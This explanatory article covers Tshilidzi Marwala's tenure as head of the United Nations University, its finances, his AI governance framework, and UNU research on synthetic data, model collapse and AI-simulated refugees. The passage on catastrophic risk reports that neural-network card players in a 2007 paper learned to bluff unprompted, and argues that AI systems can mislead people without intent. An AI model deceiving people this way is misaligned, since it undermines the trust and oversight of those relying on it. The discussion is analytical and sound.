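# Tshilidzi Marwala as Rector of the United Nations University: its work on artificial intelligence since 2023

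## The United Nations University and Marwala's appointment

Tshilidzi Marwala, a South African engineer and AI researcher, has been Rector, or head, of the United Nations University (UNU) since 1 March 2023. UNU is the research and teaching arm of the United Nations, a network of institutes with headquarters in Tokyo. Unlike most universities, it has no undergraduates. It had only 315 students in 2021, and its researchers write for diplomats and officials as well as for other academics. Under Marwala, UNU has published research and policy briefs on artificial intelligence, announced an AI institute in Bologna and advised the UN Secretary-General on new technology.

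### Founding, size and funding

The UN General Assembly took up the idea of an international university in 1969, approved it on 11 December 1972 and adopted a founding charter on 6 December 1973. Under the *UNU Charter*, the United Nations University (UNU) exists to study "the pressing global problems of human survival, development and welfare", and the UN and UNESCO sponsor it jointly. The university began work in 1975. The Assembly has amended the Charter twice since 2009, once to let UNU grant master's degrees and doctorates and once to halve the number of appointed members on its governing board.

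UNU now has 13 institutes in 12 countries, each with its own subject and director. The institute in Helsinki studies development economics, the one in Accra studies natural resources, and the one in Richmond Hill, Canada, studies water. They had 220 projects under way in 2025, according to the United Nations University's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The network is small given how spread out it is. The United Nations University's *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2025) lists 194 funded staff posts and a two-year budget of $118.3 million, or about $59 million a year for all the institutes and the headquarters.

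The United Nations University's *Budget and Finance* page lists voluntary contributions as the sole source of that money. None of it comes from the UN's regular budget or from the dues that member states must pay. For 2026–27, UNU expects $35.9 million from its endowment, $32.0 million in contributions to core operations, much of it from host governments, and $30.5 million for specific projects. Most of the rest is surplus from earlier years.

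The endowment works much like that of a private university. Donors' capital stays invested under the Secretary-General's responsibility, and each endowed institute draws a share of the return in proportion to the capital it brought in. In 1999 the governing board capped yearly withdrawals at 5 per cent of the fund's average market value over five years. The current budget uses 4.5 per cent, so yearly income of about $18 million implies a fund of roughly $400 million. UNU deliberately underestimates its overall budget by counting only money that donors have already confirmed. Its income in 2022–23 was $157.1 million.

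This arrangement spares UNU the worst of the wider UN's cash crisis but leaves it dependent on donors. In the same budget, UNU managers acknowledge that institutes without a large endowment are vulnerable when donors change their minds, and the board has urged caution about founding new ones unless the host provides substantial capital. Some donors have already turned from development research to global conflicts. UNU's estimate of project income for 2026–27 is 17 per cent below its initial estimate for 2024–25.

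### Independence and its limits

Under article II of the United Nations University Charter, UNU has autonomy within the UN, freedom of expression, and the academic freedom to choose its subjects, methods and collaborators. It also decides how to spend its funds. Its senior staff are UN officials, so article 100 of the UN Charter bars them from taking instructions from any government. In their work they answer only to the Rector.

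That freedom covers what UNU studies and concludes, but the university remains part of the UN. Its governing board, the UNU Council, has 12 appointed members, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The Secretary-General and UNESCO's Director-General choose them jointly. Both also sit on the Council, as do the Rector and the head of the UN Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR). The Council approves the work programme and budget and reports every year to the General Assembly. UN auditors check the accounts. The Assembly could also amend the Charter, including article II.

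### What a Rector can and cannot do

The Rector is UNU's "chief academic and administrative officer". He drafts the programme and budget, directs the research and training the Council has approved, and appoints the institutes' directors and other senior staff. He also makes arrangements with governments and private organisations, and accepts gifts after consulting the Council's chair.

UNU's plan for 2020–2024 had three research themes: peace and security; social change and economic development; and environment, climate and energy. The plan for 2025–2029, the first of Marwala's tenure, keeps those themes and adds "transformative technologies", which includes AI.

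Only the Council can found an institute, and it must also approve any gift that brings a financial liability or a new kind of activity. Each director has authority over their institute but must collaborate with the Rector. So when researchers at a UNU institute publish a paper on AI, the Rector may have appointed their director and encouraged the subject, but the researchers are responsible for the paper's argument.

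The Rector also cannot make rules for states or commit the UN to a position on AI. The Charter gives the Rector one narrow power to sign for the UN. With the Council's approval, the Rector concludes agreements "on behalf of the United Nations" with the countries where UNU operates, so far as UNU needs them to secure its academic freedom and autonomy. Such an agreement can settle, for instance, the legal immunities of an institute's local staff, but it gives UNU no say over the host country's technology policy.

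The Charter counts the Rector among the academic staff, with the same academic freedom in research as the rest of them. Marwala has used that freedom heavily, in newspaper articles, policy briefs and speeches.

Marwala also holds the rank of Under-Secretary-General, below only the Secretary-General and the Deputy Secretary-General. The UN's heads of humanitarian affairs, policy and global communications have the same rank. The Charter does not mention the rank, which adds nothing to the powers listed there. But governments tend to receive its holder as a senior UN official, and the heads of UN departments deal with him as an equal.

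That standing gives Marwala access to the General Assembly that the head of an ordinary think tank would not have. UNU and UNITAR jointly lead the work on training and research in UN80, the reform programme that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in March 2025. On 27 February 2026, Marwala and UNITAR's head, Michelle Gyles-McDonnough, briefed the Assembly on their proposals (UN News, *UN unveils bold overhaul of strained humanitarian system*, 2026). These included merging the UN's staff college into UNITAR, bringing the UN Research Institute for Social Development into UNU as an additional institute, and creating a coordination body under the two leaders. Marwala also suggested an AI platform to help counter disinformation and connect research with training. The decision lay with the member states. On 3 September, the staff college announced that the Assembly had endorsed its merger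 with UNITAR, with 1 January 2027 as the target date for the combined institute (UNSSC, 2026).

### The appointment

Choosing a Rector takes several steps, none of which involves a vote by member states. A nominating committee of five (three from the Council, one each from the Secretary-General and UNESCO's Director-General) draws up an alphabetical list of three to five names. The Council approves the list or sends it back. The Secretary-General then picks one candidate but needs the Director-General's agreement, which in effect gives UNESCO a veto.

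Guterres chose Marwala, with the concurrence of UNESCO's Audrey Azoulay, after what the United Nations' official notice, *Professor Tshilidzi Marwala of South Africa*, calls "an extensive international search process". Guterres announced the appointment on 25 July 2022. Marwala was then running the University of Johannesburg, whose *Prof Marwala appointed as Rector of the United Nations University* (2022) reports an agreement that he would stay there for another eight months. He succeeded David Malone of Canada, who had led UNU for ten years, on 1 March 2023, and Guterres administered his oath of office in New York on 17 April. His five-year term runs through February 2028, according to the United Nations University's *Prof. Tshilidzi Marwala Sworn in as Rector of UNU* (2023), and the Charter allows a second five-year term.

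Marwala was therefore appointed in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and took office in 2023. The official notice lists AI first among his research interests. But in his own statement, in the United Nations University's *Tshilidzi Marwala of South Africa Named as Next Rector of the United Nations University*, Guterres discussed UNU's work as a policy think tank and *Our Common Agenda*, his programme for the UN as a whole, without mentioning AI. It looks as if the UN chose an experienced university head who was also an AI engineer, some months before the AI boom made that expertise so topical.

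### Marwala's earlier career

Marwala studied mechanical engineering at Case Western Reserve University in the United States and then at the University of Pretoria. He completed a doctorate at Cambridge in 2000 with the thesis *Fault Identification Using Neural Networks and Vibration Data*. Damage changes the way a structure vibrates, but often too slightly for an engineer to identify the fault from the measurements. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples instead of following written rules, can learn the link between vibration and fault from structures whose condition engineers already know. The United Nations' *Use AI responsibly for a better world*, a July 2026 interview with Marwala, credits him in its introduction with knowing the architecture behind current AI. This is partly fair, because today's language models are also neural networks, but researchers introduced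 their design long after his doctorate.

After a year at Imperial College London and two at South African Breweries, Marwala taught at the University of the Witwatersrand from 2003 to 2008. In a 2007 paper, *Learning to Bluff*, he and Evan Hurwitz had neural-network players compete at a card game, and the players learned to bluff without being told to, because bluffing improved their results. Marwala moved to the University of Johannesburg in 2009 as dean of engineering, became deputy vice-chancellor for research in 2013 and led the university as vice-chancellor from January 2018 to February 2023. It had more than 50,000 students and nearly 6,000 staff, making it far larger than UNU. There he introduced a compulsory AI course for all students. He was also deputy chair of South Africa's presidential commission on the "fourth industrial revolution", the usual name in South African politics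 for the economic changes that AI and related technologies bring.

The United Nations University's *Professor Tshilidzi Marwala* credits Marwala with more than 25 books and names two on leadership among them. The United Nations' one-page biography, *Tshilidzi Marwala*, slightly overstates his work on AI by giving the same total for books on that subject alone. Since August 2023, he has also sat on the Scientific Advisory Board, a group of scientists who advise the Secretary-General.

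### UNU-CPR, UNU Macau and the status of UNU papers

Two of the 13 institutes do much of the AI work. The UNU Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), with offices in New York and Geneva, researches questions that the UN and its member states need answered soon and proposes solutions they could use immediately. It advises the Secretary-General on the governance of new technologies. It is the institute closest to the Rector, since it belongs to the same administrative unit as his office, and its location makes it UNU's presence at UN headquarters. McElwaine, the centre's chief operations officer, spoke for UNU when the UNU Council's annual report came before the UN's Economic and Social Council in June 2025 (McElwaine, 2025, *Introduction of Report of the Council of the United Nations University*). UNU-CPR has a budget of $6.6 million for 2026–27.

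The UNU Institute in Macau (UNU Macau) does more technical work on digital technology and sustainable development. In 2025 its researchers built an AI-based simulator that governments in the Arab region can use to test economic and social protection policies before adopting them. They also trained women's rights advocates in digital security and ran an AI competition for young people. The institute's budget for the two years is $5.8 million. About three quarters of that comes from the endowment, so UNU Macau depends less on annual fundraising than most other UNU institutes.

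Papers from UNU institutes usually carry a notice that the views in them are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the policy of UNU or the UN. This follows directly from the Charter, because authors who are free to reach their own conclusions cannot also speak for UNU or for 193 governments. A rule for AI developers recommended in a UNU brief is a proposal by the people who signed it. It becomes UN policy only if a body with the authority to adopt it, such as the General Assembly, does so, and most Assembly resolutions are themselves only recommendations to states. Marwala's articles on the UNU website have no higher status, since they are the opinions of a senior UN official writing under his own name.

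## Marwala's arguments about AI governance and UNU's new AI institutes

As Rector, Marwala has treated AI governance mainly as a problem of trade-offs, in which a rule that improves one thing people want from AI often worsens another. He set out a framework for policymakers in a brief in April 2024, wrote a book on the trade-offs later that year, and has since discussed both in articles and lectures. Over the same period, UNU announced an AI institute in Bologna and research hubs in Beijing, Shanghai and London.

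### The 2024 framework

Marwala's *Framework for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* came out on 19 April 2024. Its five pages left little room for detail. He described such a framework again the next month in an article for *The Japan Times*, which UNU republished as *We Need Effective Governance to Shape AI for Good*.

The article's framework starts with three values, transparency, truth and privacy, which Marwala wants governments to tie to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN Charter. Transparency lets outsiders evaluate a system and check that it is legal. Truth means that systems are accurate and unbiased and do not spread misinformation. Privacy covers the growing amount of personal data that AI systems collect. He adds that AI's collective benefits must never override individual rights. This absolute rule is hard to reconcile with his emphasis on balance elsewhere,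 because a government that balances interests will sometimes accept a small loss of privacy for a large gain in health.

Marwala then sets out what he calls a hierarchy for action, the practical steps that each value requires. For example, governments that want global privacy standards for training data need international institutions to set and review those standards. If they want accurate public health information, they need to give developers a reason to build tools against misinformation.

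The last part divides AI into data, algorithms, computing and applications, so that governments can regulate each one. In a later United Nations University article, *The "Doubt and Cross-Validate" Protocol* (2026), Marwala turned these categories into questions for users: who owns the data and who is missing from it, what the algorithm optimises, who controls the computers, and who can appeal when the system gets a decision wrong.

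Marwala has said most about data. In an October 2023 lecture, summarised by Tammik (2023) in *Insights from UNU Rector Tshilidzi Marwala on the governance of AI*, he warned that AI is less accurate for people who are poorly represented in the data, a problem more common in the global South. He wanted climate and development data to cross borders freely. He also suggested filling some gaps with synthetic data, though he considered it less reliable than real data. UNU published a brief on synthetic data that year. In *Digital Cooperation*, Marwala (2024) gives an example from his own research. AI systems perform poorly in Ju/'hoansi, a southern African language with only tens of thousands of speakers, because so little of it exists in digital form.

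By October 2024 Marwala had added human behaviour and incentives to his arguments about AI governance, as Mackay (2024) reported in *Addressing AI bias a moral imperative, says Prof Marwala*. He wants regulators to draw on behavioural science because people and organisations build and use AI. In *The Dynamic Link Between Human Behaviour and AI Governance* (2024), he recommends teaching ethics to everyone who makes or uses these systems. His approach to incentives draws on mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce the result the rule-maker wants. A simple example would be a law that makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which gives them a financial reason to test carefully.

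The division into data, algorithms, computing and applications is probably the most useful part of the framework for a regulator. For example, a hospital might buy a program to rank patients by urgency. The training data may leave out rural patients, the algorithm may favour common diseases, the computers may be in another country, and patients may have no way to appeal. A regulator who tested only the algorithm would miss most of this. But the framework only lists what to examine. The *Japan Times* article proposes no specific licence, test or penalty, and does not specify which authority should act when two of its values conflict.

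### The balancing problem

*The Balancing Problem in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marwala, 2024) is about reconciling conflicting aims for AI, such as transparency and security. For instance, a tax office that publishes how its fraud-detection program works helps citizens check it for bias, but also helps cheats avoid detection.

*The Balancing Problem* gives a chapter to each of 13 balances. Some are familiar policy questions, such as self-regulation against government control, or global against local rules. Others are engineering decisions that few regulators will have to make, such as which type of processor to use. Most chapters include a "payoff function", a formula for scoring the options, and examples from medicine, finance and conflict between states. Researchers have made little use of the book so far, with eight citations listed in the University of Johannesburg's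 record.

Marwala's main tool is the Pareto frontier, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. An option is on the frontier if no available alternative is better on one aim without being worse on another. Options below the frontier are wasteful because one aim could be improved without making another worse.

He turns this into a ten-step procedure. A developer or regulator lists the good and bad effects of a system, chooses a measure for each and collects data. They then look for changes that improve at least one good effect without worsening any bad one, make those changes and measure again. When no such changes remain, they use multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria. The remaining steps are to check the result against ethics and law, consult the people affected and record the reasons for each choice.

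In a healthcare example, Marwala measures an AI system's accuracy by the share of correct diagnoses and by patients' outcomes. He measures its transparency by how well doctors understand its decisions and how satisfied patients are with the explanations. The developers then test methods for explaining the decisions and keep those that add transparency without making care worse.

The book gives no figures for this case, so the ones below are invented. They describe three diagnostic systems that a health regulator might compare.

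| System | Correct diagnoses | Decisions that doctors can explain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 40% |
| B | 94% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 85% |

B is as accurate as A and easier to explain, so the regulator can discard A. But B and C are both on the frontier, which gives no basis for choosing between them. Multi-criteria analysis can pick a winner, but it does not set the weights, so someone must first decide how much each aim counts. With a simple weighted average, B wins if accuracy carries more than about 86 per cent of the weight, and C wins if it carries less.

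Marwala insists that no change may reduce the quality of care, which would rule out C, with its four extra wrong diagnoses per hundred patients. But he brings this ethical rule to the procedure from outside, and the rule alone excludes C. Whether it does so is also open to dispute, because doctors who understand a system's reasoning may catch more of its mistakes, so doctors using C could make better diagnoses than doctors using B.

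Marwala partly concedes the point. The book warns that a Pareto-efficient result can be unfair unless someone has made fairness an aim or a constraint. He goes further in the United Nations University article *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Save the SDGs on Its Own* (2026), which discusses AI that rations water in a drought. He argues that an algorithm can identify who should receive less water, but that questions such as who sets the thresholds and who may challenge them "lie entirely outside the model".

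So naming a trade-off does not tell a regulator how to settle it, but it forces officials to measure both sides and can reveal options that give up very little. The tax office could let independent auditors inspect its program in confidence, which would keep much of the benefit of transparency without helping the cheats. No general method could set the right weights for every country, and elected governments may be the proper bodies to choose them. But a regulator who has to decide next month will need more than Marwala's advice, in the October 2024 talk, to seek the "optimal combination" and avoid extremes.

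Marwala has become more specific about self-regulation and state control. The book's abstract says only that the two must coexist. *Standards for AI Governance Are Necessary for Africa's Flourishing Future* (2024) argues for standards, the technical rules that expert bodies agree on and companies often adopt voluntarily. In the 2026 article, he draws a distinction between the roles of standards and legislation that a regulator could act on. Standards bodies can issue guidance long before a parliament passes a law, but only the law can determine whether the developer, the owner or the operator is liable when a system causes harm.

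### Accuracy and truth

Marwala's best-known slogan is that accuracy is not truth. He argued this at length in a July 2024 article for the South African *Daily Maverick* that is also on the United Nations University website. Accuracy measures how well a system's output matches the data overall, but he argues that the truth of a single statement does not come in degrees. For example, he was born in the village of Duthuni, so a claim that he was born in London is simply false.

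Marwala gave the example of asking Google's chatbot Gemini who Tshianeo Marwala was. Tshianeo was his grandmother, who made clay pots, but Gemini described a former head of the University of Johannesburg known for work on AI, who is Tshilidzi Marwala himself. There is far more about him than about her on the internet. He had used the same chatbot to search for information for *The Balancing Problem*.

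Suppose, in another invented example, that 10 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and a program classifies all 1,000 as healthy. The program is 99 per cent accurate because 990 of its results are correct, but it misses all 10 people who have the disease.

Marwala's technical explanation is weaker. He blames mean squared error, a common measure that averages the squared gaps between predictions and outcomes, and argues that it cannot deal with yes-or-no facts. But it can, because it gives better forecasts of such facts a lower error. If an event happens (counted as 1), a forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, while a forecast of 0.1 has one of 0.81. Mean squared error also doesn't explain the mistake about his grandmother, because developers first train language models mainly to predict the next piece of text, using a different measure. Marwala gives a better explanation in *The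 Algorithmic Problem in Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), where he argues that statistical methods that favour the most probable answer neglect rare cases.

The July 2024 article also applies the slogan to a separate problem, data that measure the wrong thing. Amazon built a recruitment tool that learned from the CVs of past applicants, most of them men, and the tool marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Greater accuracy on the same data would not have helped, because the data reflected past hiring rather than applicants' ability.

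Deciding how much accuracy is enough is difficult for regulators. In the 2025 article, Marwala asks whether a doctor should rely on an AI diagnosis given with 95 per cent confidence, and whether a judge should consider an estimated 70 per cent chance that someone will reoffend. He leaves both questions open but calls for combining statistical measures with ethical oversight. The answer surely depends on the consequences of a mistake. A 95 per cent chance of disease is ample reason for another blood test but may be too low to justify major surgery.

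Marwala repeated the argument in his keynote at the UNU Macau AI Conference 2025, which UNU released as part of the *UNU Rector AI Lecture Series II*, and at a University of Johannesburg law conference in July 2026, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Accuracy Is Not Truth*.

### Advice to users and lawmakers in 2026

In his July 2026 interview with the United Nations, Marwala advised AI users to "always doubt it, always verify what it tells you". The "Doubt and Cross-Validate" article, published two weeks later, compares AI to a capable junior analyst whose work someone must check whenever the stakes are high. He wants organisations to treat checking as part of the system, not as an extra cost.

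Marwala does not want people to wait for perfect tools. He argues that a soil sensor less accurate than a laboratory can still transform farming where no laboratory exists. In the interview he made a similar case for cheap breast cancer screening, adding that the worst it can do is send a healthy person to a doctor. That is wrong, because a screening test can also miss a cancer and falsely reassure the patient. The August article does list false negatives among the errors to catch. The advice to verify is also hardest to follow where Marwala expects AI to help most. A farmer without a laboratory has nothing to check the sensor against, so someone else has to test it before it reaches the farmer.

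Marwala argues that lawmakers need to understand AI better. "You can't regulate what you don't fully understand," he told Geneva Solutions (2026) during the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. In the fuller version of his argument, in the United Nations University's *You Can't Regulate AI Without Fully Understanding It* (2026), policymakers need not become engineers, but they should know enough to ask good questions and notice when a company's claims do not hold up. This is more reasonable than requiring full understanding, since parliaments regulate medicines and aircraft with the help of specialist agencies. UNU offers a free online AI literacy course. According to UNU's summary of the Geneva Solutions article, in the same interview he also cited UNU-CPR's scientific advice on AI deception and verification.

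He also told Geneva Solutions that rules for AI infrastructure should cover energy, water and land. In *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility* (2026), Marwala argues that governments should assess AI's environmental effects from the mining of raw materials to the disposal of old hardware. He cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres could use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, and argues that nearby communities may bear much of the burden while seeing little of the benefit. The article also calls for AI governance that includes more people, adapts quickly, relies on independent evidence and is coordinated across borders. Marwala fears that without coordination, companies that dislike one country's rules will move to another.

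### Catastrophic risk

Marwala has said little as Rector about superintelligence or the possibility that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Asked in the July 2026 interview what about AI keeps him awake at night, he gave four answers: companies moving to avoid regulation, algorithms that neglect rare events, systems too fast for people to understand, and the habit of treating AI as a single thing. The October article calls for scientific evidence to replace both hype and "exaggerated fears", without specifying which fears. In the October 2023 lecture he warned that, without regulation, people could create a "digital Frankenstein", a phrase he took from the technology critic Tristan Harris.

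Marwala's clearest statement on the existential threat from AI predates his time at UNU. In *Will the Fourth Industrial Revolution deliver us unto the gods*, Marwala (2020) called the threat "minimal" until machines become generally intelligent and develop consciousness, but "still real". He reasoned that the systems of the time were each good at a single task, and that a machine would need consciousness to form an intention to cause harm.

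The first reason no longer applies, since one model can now write software, translate and answer medical questions. The second was already doubtful in 2020. The software card players in Marwala's 2007 paper learned to bluff, and nobody would call them conscious. A system can mislead people, or cause greater harm, without intending anything in the human sense. His 2020 argument is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe, although this does not show that one is likely. His governance framework does not address that possibility separately.

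### The Bologna institute

The largest of UNU's new AI projects, an institute in Bologna, began before Marwala took office. A team of international experts completed a feasibility study in 2022, according to UNU's *New UNU Institute in Italy Will Drive Global Collaboration in Big Data*. On 12 June 2023, three months into Marwala's term, representatives of UNU, the Italian government, the Emilia-Romagna region and the University of Bologna met to plan the institute's work. The *Joint statement* (2023) by Italy, the region and UNU announced the institute's "pending establishment".

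In October 2024 Marwala described the launch of UNU's big data institute in Bologna as "upcoming". UNU presented the institute at the world fair in Osaka in September 2025, which ANSA's *UN University announces Bologna institute* (2025) called the official announcement. Marwala noted there that Bologna has the world's oldest university. On 12 December 2025 UNU reported that it had signed agreements with Italy to establish the institute, and that builders were still working on its premises (United Nations University, *UNU Signs Agreements to Establish New Institute Focused on Big Data*, 2025).

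The Italian government and the region are supporting the project, which UNU could hardly pursue without them because it relies on voluntary contributions. The agreements still needed to be ratified after they were signed. Italy's constitution requires parliament to authorise the ratification of treaties that cost public money or change Italian law, and an agreement to fund a UN institute and grant it legal immunities would normally do both.

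Descriptions of the institute's subject have become broader since 2023, when its purpose was to use big data and AI for "managing human habitat change", which seems to mean changes in the places where people live. By October 2024 Marwala described its subject as AI, big data and sustainable development. In July 2026 Geneva Solutions reported that the institute would be dedicated to AI and big data and would bring policymakers "closer to the algorithms". The December 2025 announcement still included the original phrase under its headline, so UNU may have changed its emphasis more than the institute's formal remit.

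The Bologna institute had not opened by July 2026, when Geneva Solutions reported that UNU "will open" it as its 14th. Four years after the feasibility study, UNU had signed agreements for the institute, but the building was unfinished and the institute had produced no research.

### The hubs and the Macau conferences

UNU's hubs are smaller operations inside other institutions. UNU Macau and Tsinghua University set up a hub in Beijing on "ethical and responsible" AI development, hosted by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Marwala signed the agreement with Bin Yang of Tsinghua, according to appliedHE's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Establish Beijing Hub*. AI Spectrum India also lists a UNU hub in Shanghai on AI and finance, and describes the two as among UNU's first in mainland China. A third AI hub, at SOAS University of London, covers climate, governance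 and culture, according to UNU's *UNU, SOAS and ICEED Launch UNU Hub at the University of London*.

The Beijing hub gives UNU a base in one of the two countries that, as Marwala wrote in May 2024, largely develop and control AI. That could be valuable if it helps Chinese researchers and foreign officials work together, but a launch agreement shows only that the partners intend to do so. The hubs will have to be judged by what they publish.

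UNU Macau's AI conferences bring researchers and officials together and give Marwala a regular platform. His 2025 keynote discussed how universities and research institutes can promote AI literacy, design incentives and help write regulations. UNU also launched its Global AI Network in Macau in April 2024, with more than 40 founding members from companies, universities, governments and civil society. Their task is to produce policy recommendations that help the global South benefit from AI. On 15 December 2025, the network released a report on what the United Nations University's *Evidence-based Solutions for a Sustainable Future* page calls "key milestones" in collaboration. The report describes the network's own activities, so a government's adoption of one of the network's recommendations would be better evidence of its effect.

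## UNU research on synthetic data and simulated refugees

UNU researchers have published two papers on whether artificial data can stand in for real people. A 2023 policy brief co-written by Marwala covers synthetic data, which a computer model makes to imitate real data. A 2025 working paper by Eduardo Albrecht of UNU-CPR describes two chatbots, one playing a Sudanese refugee and the other a paramilitary commander.

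### The 2023 brief

*The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich, 2023) discusses what synthetic data could do for poorer countries. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs works on AI policy at UNU-CPR, and Serge Stinckwich heads research at UNU Macau.

The oldest methods of producing synthetic data estimate the missing entries in a dataset from the existing ones, a subject Marwala had researched for years before joining UNU. Most developers now use a generative model, a neural network that learns the patterns in real examples and then produces new examples. Chatbots work this way, so their text is also synthetic data. A generative model trained on hospital records might learn that older patients more often have high blood pressure. It could then produce records of fictional patients that show the same pattern.

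Like Marwala's October 2023 lecture, the brief argues that synthetic data could fill some gaps in data from the global South. Synthetic records could also let researchers work with medical data without seeing real patients' records, often at lower cost than collecting new data.

The authors illustrate this with a small dataset in which men outnumber women.

| Training data | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
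|---|---|---|
| 20 men, 12 women | 97% | 65% |
| 20 men, 12 women, 8 synthetic women | 97% | 85% |

The authors say these figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Adding eight synthetic women makes the two groups equal in size, and the error rate for women falls from 35% to 15%. Accuracy for women stays below accuracy for men because the authors assume that synthetic data will never quite match real data.

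Whether a real system would improve this much depends on the data used to generate the eight synthetic women. A generative model trained only on the 12 real women has no other information about women. If all 12 live in cities, the synthetic women will probably resemble city dwellers too, and the system will still do badly in villages. Developers could get some of the same benefit by giving the 12 real women more weight in training. Synthetic data is more useful when its makers can also draw on another source, such as a larger dataset from another country or a scientific model of a disease. A proper experiment would compare adding the eight synthetic women with giving the real ones extra weight and with adding eight more real women. It would test every version on real women who were not in the training data.

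Marwala and colleagues warn that a narrow dataset produces narrow synthetic data, citing a study of artificial chest X-rays as an example. They also warn that a generative model fitted too closely to its source data can produce records that reveal a real person's details. This warning is hard to reconcile with the brief's list of benefits, which includes the absence of personally identifiable information.

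The brief recommends that developers draw on diverse sources, use more than one type of generative model, measure and publish the quality of the results, and protect the data from attack. It also recommends that they label or watermark synthetic data and use real data where possible. Its main proposals for governments and the UN are global quality standards, ethical guidelines, research networks that include the global South, and a working group on synthetic data within the UN's wider efforts on AI governance.

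### The 2024 guidelines

UNU then convened an international committee, chaired by Philippe De Wilde of the University of Kent, to turn the brief into fuller guidance. *Recommendations on the Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (De Wilde, Arora and colleagues, 2024) contains 13 recommendations. Its eight authors include all three who wrote the brief.

The committee's most useful addition is its recommendation that developers validate models on real data, even those trained on synthetic data. In the brief's example, this would show whether the eight synthetic women had helped. The committee also wants developers to document any remaining bias with the help of social scientists, and to update synthetic data as conditions change. It argues that global standards will work only if local authorities have the means to enforce them.

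The guidelines also include a risk that the brief does not mention, which the committee calls exclusion. If officials can generate data about a marginalised group without involving its members, they have less reason to consult them. Better technology would not solve this, since more convincing data would make it easier to leave people out.

The guidelines' table of benefits is more carefully worded on privacy, stating that synthetic data "should not" contain personal information, although the text below the table still states flatly that it contains none. The recommendations no longer include the advice to prefer real data, but De Wilde and colleagues still warn generally against assuming that synthetic data is as good as real data.

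### Training models on model output

The 2023 brief warned that as AI-generated material fills the internet, generative models trained on it might undergo what researchers call model collapse. It cited an early paper on the problem by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues.

Suppose one in every 100 texts mentions a rare disease, and a model learns this rate perfectly and writes 100 new texts. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If none does, and developers train the next model on those texts alone, neither it nor any later model learns about the disease. Rare subjects disappear one by one in this way, leaving the common ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) explains that a language model in a loop with no real data eventually produces only a single outcome.

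How much model collapse matters in practice depends largely on whether developers throw away their old data. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some count any loss of quality, while others require errors to grow without limit. In one study of image models, errors doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off, and researchers disagreed about whether that was a collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume that developers delete all their data after each round.

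The mathematical results are more reassuring when developers keep their existing data. According to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), earlier work found that the damage stays bounded if each round adds new data to the old. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, developers can avoid collapse even as real data shrinks to a tiny share of the total. It also gives artificial counterexamples in which those assumptions fail and collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

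Large experiments have produced mixed results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone gave no such advantage, and textbook-style text written from scratch by a model did notably worse. Kang and colleagues studied only one round of training, so they could not test what happens over several generations.

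The danger described in the brief is therefore real, but outright collapse looks avoidable. The gradual loss of rare cases is more worrying for UNU's purposes, because the people the brief is meant to help are often the rare cases. Small languages and minority groups could disappear from the data while a model's average performance still looked good.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found something similar with gender. They repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had generated, then asked it to identify the occupations of real people. Their bias score, which measures how unequally the model recognised men and women in the same job, rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed in the first round, so a developer watching only that test would have missed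 the problem. By the fifth round, the test score had fallen from 42 to 32 per cent.

The pattern differed when the model wrote complete biographies from a few examples instead of continuing the opening words of real ones. Its bias score rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5. Proskurina and colleagues used one small model and only English biographies, and they did not try to correct the gender balance, which the UNU brief proposes doing. Their experiment shows that synthetic data can widen the kind of gap it is meant to close, but it does not refute the brief's example.

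The brief's advice to prefer real data has held up well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the training data as the standard remedy for model collapse, so it is odd that the 2024 guidelines dropped this recommendation. Watermarks would help developers distinguish synthetic data from real data, though they are unlikely to identify all of it.

### Ask Amina and Ask Abdalla

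The brief and the guidelines are about data for training AI models. A simulated person raises a similar problem more directly, because an official might act on its answers. Albrecht (2025) tested two such personas in *Does the United Nations need agents?* "Ask Amina" simulates a middle-aged woman in the Metche refugee camp in Chad. "Ask Abdalla" simulates a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that many of the refugees fled.

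Albrecht, then a senior fellow at UNU-CPR, is the paper's only author. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Fournier-Tombs for her guidance but does not mention Marwala. According to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025), Abdalla began in a class Albrecht taught on AI for conflict prevention.

To build each persona, a software agent collected several dozen surveys, reports and articles about refugees or fighters in the region, then added a similar number of cultural sources, including folklore, religious texts, local news and social media. Using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches this collection for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model from OpenAI. The model then writes an answer in character, and a video avatar speaks it.

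Albrecht calls the software an "anthropologist agent", though he concedes that the pilot fell far short of that ideal. Unlike an anthropologist, the software did not live among the people it studied. Internet access in Darfur is also very limited, so Albrecht sought much of the region's online material from nearby towns and Sudanese people abroad.

### How well Amina performed

Albrecht asked Amina 20 questions from four surveys that he had kept out of its document collection. He counted an answer as correct if it matched the most likely answer for the real refugees. Amina got 16 right, or 80 per cent.

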